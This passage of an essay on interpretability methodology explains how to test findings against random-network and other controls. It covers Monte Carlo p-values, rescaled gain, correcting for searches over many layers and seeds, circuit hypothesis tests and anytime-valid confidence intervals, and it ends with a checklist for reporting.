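Reproducibility is another possible defence. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none.

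Removing the stable features worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features did.

The descriptions contain information about a feature's quality that the interpretability score leaves out. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with 0.88 accuracy.

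A reproducible result may not depend on training. An edge detector, for example, is untrained but gives the same output every time. Repeating the feature count on a GPT-2 with random weights would test this. If its features did not reappear across seeds, reproducibility would distinguish trained from random models, which the usual score does not. Some unstable features may also reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same subspace, which each autoencoder divides up differently. Keeping only stable features would discard that part of the model.

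### Three readings of a high random-model score

A high score on a random network can mean that the metric doesn't detect what training adds, that the structure it measures comes from the data, or that this structure comes from the architecture. Each explanation predicts a different result in a follow-up experiment.

| Reading | Follow-up experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is blind | Score explanations that are wrong in a known way | Wrong explanations score as high as right ones |
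| The structure lies in the data | Score the raw inputs without a network, then replace them with noise | Raw inputs score high and noise scores low |
| The architecture supplies the structure | Feed noise into random networks with different architectures | Noise scores high after some architectures but not before |

To test the first reading, researchers need to introduce errors that match the claim. Swapping the descriptions of two latents would lower almost any interpretability score, so the drop would show only that the score isn't completely insensitive to errors. It is harder to show that the score distinguishes a latent for a word from a latent for a concept. A researcher could test this with passages that use "trainers" for shoes and others that use it for people. If the latent is described as "sports shoes" but is active on both, the score should fall. Random passages can't reveal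 this error because they rarely contain the word.

Heap and colleagues trained a very small autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. It explained clearly less variance than the standard version, but its interpretability scores were similar. Those scores measure whether descriptions fit the latents, not whether the latents account for the activations.

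The noise control in the same study is relevant to the second reading. Interpretability fell to chance when tokens had no consistent vectors, so the latents depend on regularities in the input. But Heap and colleagues fed the noise into the trained model. To explain the scores of random models, the control should use a random model.

Comparing architectures can also help separate the effects of a saliency method from those of convolution. Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on fully connected networks, which have no convolutions, and its maps didn't respond to randomised weights there either, so the method must be at least partly responsible for its edge-like maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct its input.

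The data and the architecture can both contribute to the structure an autoencoder finds, so it is best to vary both in the same experiment. Heap and colleagues did this by training autoencoders on artificial sparse inputs and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance, before and after passing each through a random two-layer network. The autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the original sparse inputs than the original noise. The difference was much smaller after the network, because its outputs were fairly sparse for both kinds of input. In this small example, much of the structure came from the architecture.

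Real word vectors differed less from noise before the random network, and both became easier to reconstruct after it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in a full language model. Repeating the four-way comparison on a random Pythia model would help settle this, using real or noise embeddings as input and training autoencoders before and after the random layers.

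## Testing against the controls and reporting the result

In the 2009 dead salmon study, a standard analysis of scans of the fish's brain found apparent responses to photographs of people in social situations. The analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

An alignment search that tries many layers, positions and seeds can find a good match by chance. Comparing the result with one random network doesn't rule this out, so the researcher has to compare it with many.

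### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how to turn the random-model baseline into a Monte Carlo test, which estimates a probability from repeated random draws.

1. The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as IIA on held-out pairs, and computes it for the trained network. This is $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. A program draws $B$ randomised networks of the kind the researcher has chosen.
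3. The program runs the whole method from scratch on each randomised network, which gives the null scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
4. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The formula is based on ranks. If the trained network were another random network, its score would be equally likely to take any place among the $B+1$ scores, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, a network that beat every draw would get a p-value of 0, which no finite number of draws can support.

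The test is valid for any number of draws, but the smallest possible p-value depends on that number. It is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100. With 20 draws, a single random network that matches the trained one raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095.

### Three tests on probes

The researchers tried this test on three linear probes, with 100 randomised networks for each. The first probe used BERT's average activations to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. It beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results never differed significantly from those on the randomised copies. Its advantage over those copies did grow in the later layers.

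The second probe predicted parts of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common tag. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already readable from the token embeddings and remains readable after random layers, so the test measures only what the trained layers add.

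The third test read place coordinates from Pythia-160M. The readout explained about 45% of the variance from the trained embeddings alone and 38% after random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end of the model the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

A small improvement can amount to 25 standard deviations when the random networks hardly differ from one another. The number of standard deviations measures how clearly a difference stands out from the noise, so readers also need to know how large the difference is.

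### Rescaled gain

Take an invented example. DAS reaches an IIA of 0.93 on a trained network, and on 20 random networks it averages 0.62, with a maximum of 0.71. No null score reaches 0.93, so the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The rescaled gain expresses the size of the difference as a share of the largest difference possible:

$$g=\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\bar T_{\text{null}}}{1-\bar T_{\text{null}}}=\frac{0.93-0.62}{1-0.62}=0.82$$

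The trained network's gain is 0.82, meaning that it covers 82% of the distance between the average random network and a perfect score. A report needs both the gain and the p-value because if the network's IIA had been only 0.72, the p-value would still be 0.048, but the gain would be 0.26.

The gain can be misleading when random networks score high. With a null average of 0.96, an observed score of 0.98 gives a gain of 0.50, although the scores differ by only 2 swaps in every 100. Any fault in the baseline, such as random networks that always give the same answer, also affects the gain.

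A perfect score may also be the wrong upper limit. Alpaca answered only 85% of the price questions correctly, so even a correct causal model of its method might not reach an IIA of 1. A researcher who divides scores by a lower limit should say so and report the unscaled scores too.

### Searching many sites and keeping the best seed

Suppose a researcher searches 12 layers of a network with three seeds each and reports the best of the 36 scores, but computes only one score for each of 20 random networks. If the network under study is no better than a random one, and all 56 scores are independent draws from the same distribution, each score is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the highest comes from the network under study is therefore 36/56, or 64%. The researcher would get a p-value of 0.048 in 64% of such studies, instead of the correct 4.8%.

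The remedy is to make the maximum itself the score:

$$T=\max_{\ell,\,s}\ \mathrm{IIA}_{\ell,s}$$

where $\ell$ runs over the sites and $s$ over the seeds. Each random network then gets the same 36 searches and contributes only its best result. The comparison is between 21 maxima, and a network with nothing to find comes first once in 21 times. Scores from neighbouring layers or from different seeds are probably correlated, which makes the real inflation smaller than 64%, but the researcher doesn't have to estimate the correlation because the control runs share it.

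The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0014, and reaching it requires at least 719 random networks, whereas taking the maximum requires only 20.

The null maxima can also help locate the variable, because any layer of the trained network that scores above all 20 of them stands out even after allowing for the search. This works badly if random networks score much higher at one layer than elsewhere, since every maximum then comes from that layer and real differences at the others are hidden. To put the layers on a common scale, the researcher can subtract each layer's average score and divide by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. Both should be computed over all 21 networks, including the trained one, so that every network is treated the same way.

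Some researchers choose the best site and seed on one set of swaps and report the score on another. This removes the inflation that comes from luck with a particular set of swaps, but not the inflation that comes from having 36 chances to create structure. The random networks should therefore go through the same selection, and the same tuning of anything else the researcher adjusted while watching the score, such as the subspace size or the learning rate.

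### Null scores that fit the question

A p-value is only as reliable as the null draws used to compute it, and random networks don't provide suitable draws for every score. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the score depends on how closely a gradient aligns with a particular direction in a model's weight space. The researchers did not randomise the weights because gradients in a random network are orders of magnitude larger, so the null scores would reflect numerical problems.

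The researchers used directions that carry no information about the quantity in question. A direction $u$ and its opposite $-u$ are equally likely, so the expected score is 0. For a model with $P$ trained parameters, the scores have a spread of $1/\sqrt{P}$, which is 0.001 for a million parameters. They then checked this predicted spread on their own setup.

A control can also fail on some of its random draws, which distorts the average. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often two defensible ways of analysing a model lead to different claims about its circuit for a behaviour. Across all circuit sizes combined, the claims differed in 73% of comparisons for discovered circuits and 68% for random circuits of matching size, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable.

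The cause was circuit size. A random circuit of more than 1,000 edges touches all 156 components of the model, so every such circuit leads to the same claim and looks perfectly stable. When the researchers compared circuits of the same size, the rates were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones at one level of detail, and 27% and 38% at a coarser level. The study already had 1,000 sets of random draws, so more would not have helped. Plotting the null scores separately for each size would expose the problem.

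Null draws should also pass through every step that could produce the effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests a direction fitted to represent which answer option a cue in the prompt points to. One control is a random direction drawn with the same covariance as the activations. The other shuffles the option labels and repeats the whole fit. The researchers call the shuffled control the stricter test, and it was the one that discriminated in their results. A random direction never goes through the fitting, so it can't show how much of an effect the fitting produces. A random-rotation baseline for DAS has the same weakness.

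A claim that a training method changes a model's internal geometry is naturally compared with the variation between repeated runs of that method. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns against a "borrowed null", meaning run-to-run variation taken from a different training method. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the measured change was about 20 standard deviations from the borrowed average, and between 17 and 20 when compared with the method's own variation. Using the borrowed null made little difference here, but the correct null was needed to find that out.

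These distances are calculated from few values. One comparison in the study used 15 pairs of runs, and the rank formula can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06, with 15 draws. Pairs that share a run also aren't independent. An effect of 16 or 20 standard deviations hardly needs a formal test, but the significance of an effect of three would depend heavily on the assumed tail of the distribution.

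### What a low p-value means

The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. Rejecting it means something about the trained network raises the score. The cause may be the proposed algorithm, a different algorithm that shares some of its variables, or an output that swaps can change more easily than a random network's. A p-value of 0.048 therefore does not mean that the causal model has a 95% probability of being right.

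Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use a known algorithm, but in one of them a rotation reached an IIA of 0.75 for the wrong algorithm. In a similar task, rotations have stayed at chance on small random networks, so the wrong algorithm would probably have passed a comparison with a random network.

Null scores for further tests can come from other controls. If they come from networks trained on a different rule for the same inputs, a low p-value is also evidence against the explanation that any confident network would score as well. The p-value formula doesn't apply to control causal models, because a researcher picks a few rivals by hand instead of sampling them at random. A report should list their scores next to the hypothesis's score, without a p-value. Even if the hypothesis gets a perfect score and beats all of them, an untested algorithm might score just as well.

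The score must also match the claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, distinguishes between whether a probe can decode a concept and how changing that concept affects the output. A probe that beats 100 random networks supports only a claim about decoding. IIA does measure the effects of changes, but only for the kinds of swap in the test set.

A high p-value is weak evidence that a variable is absent. With 20 draws, the trained network has to beat every random network for a low p-value, so one random network that scores well by chance can hide a modest effect. BERT's failure on sentiment, for example, may only mean that averaging the vectors for words such as "awful" and "wonderful" already gives a probe most of the necessary information.

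The p-value also applies only to the one trained network that was tested. A researcher who wants to claim that networks of this kind usually learn the algorithm has to train several and test each one.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Researchers who study circuits face a similar problem, since a circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour only because it is large. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and a circuit as a subset of the edges between them. To run a circuit on its own, the researchers fill the edges outside it with activations from a corrupted prompt, in which they have changed the key words.

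They propose three strict tests of an ideal circuit.

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should have about the same chance of outperforming each other. The researchers allowed this chance to lie between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and measure the change. Many repetitions show how much the removal of a useless edge changes the score, and each real edge has to do more than that. They apply the Bonferroni correction because they test many edges.

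They tested six published circuits. Two come from transformers compiled with Tracr, so the correct circuit is known and they serve as positive controls.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | reverse a sequence; compute the share of one token | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | continue a sequence that occurred earlier | fail | pass | pass |
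| Docstring | predict the next variable name in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | name the recipient in a sentence | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | complete a year so that an event ends after it began | fail | fail | fail |

In the first two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject it, whereas passing the Monte Carlo test requires rejecting the null hypothesis. Failures in the first two tests are more informative than passes, because a small dataset makes these tests easier to pass, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often a flawed circuit would pass.

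Two more flexible tests compare the candidate circuit with random circuits. In the sufficiency test, the researchers drew 100 random circuits of a chosen size and tested whether the candidate reproduces the model's behaviour more faithfully than at least 90% of all such circuits. At a 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100. Twenty draws would be too few, because a candidate that beats only 90% of all such circuits would still beat all 20 in 12% of tests.

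Circuits that fail every strict test can still be far better than chance. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

These random circuits are a weaker control than they may seem, because nobody searched for them. Researchers found the published circuits by examining the model and keeping what worked. A fair comparison would repeat the same search where there should be nothing to find, for example with shuffled answers. A search done by hand is hard to repeat, but automatic methods make this practical.

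The second flexible test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include edges from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed.

In a follow-up experiment on the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers filled the removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit. The result also means that a p-value from this test could depend on how the researcher fills in the missing activations.

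The tests helped identify unnecessary parts of the circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

### Certifying a score while the results come in

So far the uncertainty has come from the choice of networks. An IIA also varies with the swaps in the test set. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality puts the true IIA within

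$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 0.043.

The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the score every 100 swaps and stops when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks and whenever they stop. The simplest version divides the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$. After 1,000 swaps, the margin is 0.095, more than twice the earlier margin.

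A second version narrows the interval when the results vary little. For each possible value $m$ of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the results $Y_t$, each between 0 and 1:

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier results. If $m$ is the true score, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method discards every $m$ at which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval.

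Asiaee tried both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits. He reduced its second hidden layer from 512 neurons to 256, then swapped activations in the full and reduced networks and measured how often their answers agreed. When he kept the 256 neurons with the most variable activations and swapped each with 10% probability, the answers agreed about 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 swaps to certify at least 90% agreement, and the simpler method needed 1,141.

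The same experiment shows why a certificate can't replace a control. A network with 256 randomly chosen neurons agreed with the original 95% of the time, and the betting method certified it at 0.90 after 249 swaps. Replacing about a tenth of the neurons probably changes few answers, so a high score is easy to get. With a swap probability of 50%, agreement fell to 69% for the most variable neurons and 52% for the random ones, and the method certified none of the reduced networks. The certificate is valid only for the kind of swap the researcher declares.

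A researcher can also use the method to focus on swaps that seem likely to fail. The researcher then weights each result to correct for how much more or less often the new sampling picks that swap, so the estimate keeps its original target. In Asiaee's experiments, this didn't save work when the score was already high, and certifying the most variable neurons took 131 swaps instead of 64.

Paired comparisons are more useful for controls, because a researcher who tests two explanations on the same swaps can compute an interval for the difference between their scores. When Asiaee compared random pruning with a method that merges neurons, the difference was 0.033. The simpler interval had a margin of 0.067, too wide to show which method scored higher, while the betting interval had a margin of 0.016, which was narrow enough. The same calculation would work for comparing a hypothesis with its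 control causal model. For random networks, the interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because even a million swaps on one random network don't show how another would score.

Asiaee also points out that the intervals apply to a single score chosen in advance. Someone who scans many components and reports the best has to correct for the number of candidates or tell readers that the interval is too optimistic.

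### Cost and exploratory work

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that testing need not take much compute, since no one has to retrain the model and several kinds of randomisation take a single forward pass or less. This is true for methods that take little compute themselves, such as linear probes. But DAS uses most of its compute on the search, and each random network needs its own search.

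In the example with 12 layers and three seeds, 20 controls require 720 searches. If each search takes up to ten minutes, as in Geiger and colleagues' small networks, the controls would take up to 120 hours. Studying only one layer, chosen in advance, reduces this to 60 searches and at most 10 hours.

A researcher who plans 20 draws can also stop as soon as one random network reaches the trained network's score, because the p-value can then no longer fall below 0.05. For a very large model, even 20 draws may take too much compute. Five random networks can't give a p-value below about 0.17, but the researcher can still report their scores without a test to show roughly what the search achieves on an untrained network.

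Exploratory work arguably doesn't need these checks, because its purpose is to find hypotheses. The dead-salmon paper excludes such work from its framework for this reason. I think that is right until the researcher makes a claim from the results. A researcher who has tried 30 causal models and kept one can't test it with the same swaps as if it had been the only candidate. Either the controls have to repeat the selection, or the test has to use new data and a site fixed beforehand. Running a single random network during exploration is also worthwhile, since it may save weeks of work on a pattern that any network would show.

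Measuring an explanation's usefulness for a practical task also requires a comparison, because an explanation drawn from a random network might do equally well. So another objection, that explanations should be judged by their usefulness, doesn't remove the need for controls.

### What to report

A reader should be able to judge the comparison without rerunning it, which requires the following information.

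1. Which controls the researcher ran, why the structure should be absent from each, and which explanation each would rule out. For random networks, this includes which weights were random and how large they were.
2. The search budget for the trained network and for every control: training examples, steps, sites, seeds, subspace sizes and any tuning. If a control received less, the report should give the reason.
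3. The scores for all seeds and sites, along with the rule for choosing the best. If the p-value concerns a maximum, every control score should be a maximum over the same choices.
4. How the held-out swaps differ from the training swaps. New pairs of old names test less than new names do. The report should also describe how the researcher sampled the swaps and whether the number was fixed in advance.
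5. How the researcher scored the output: which answers counted, how often each occurred after the swaps, how often the causal model's answer should have changed, and what a swap with no effect would score.
6. The capacity of the alignment map, including its type, number of free parameters and number of layers, with results for simpler and more flexible maps where possible.
7. Every null score, in a plot or a table, as well as the number of draws, the p-value and the rescaled gain. An average of 0.62 could come from 20 similar networks or from a few that score 0.90 and many that sit at the floor.
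8. The controls that failed or didn't work as planned. If a control causal model scored as high as the hypothesis, or a random network never changed its answer, readers need to know that as much as they need the successful comparisons.
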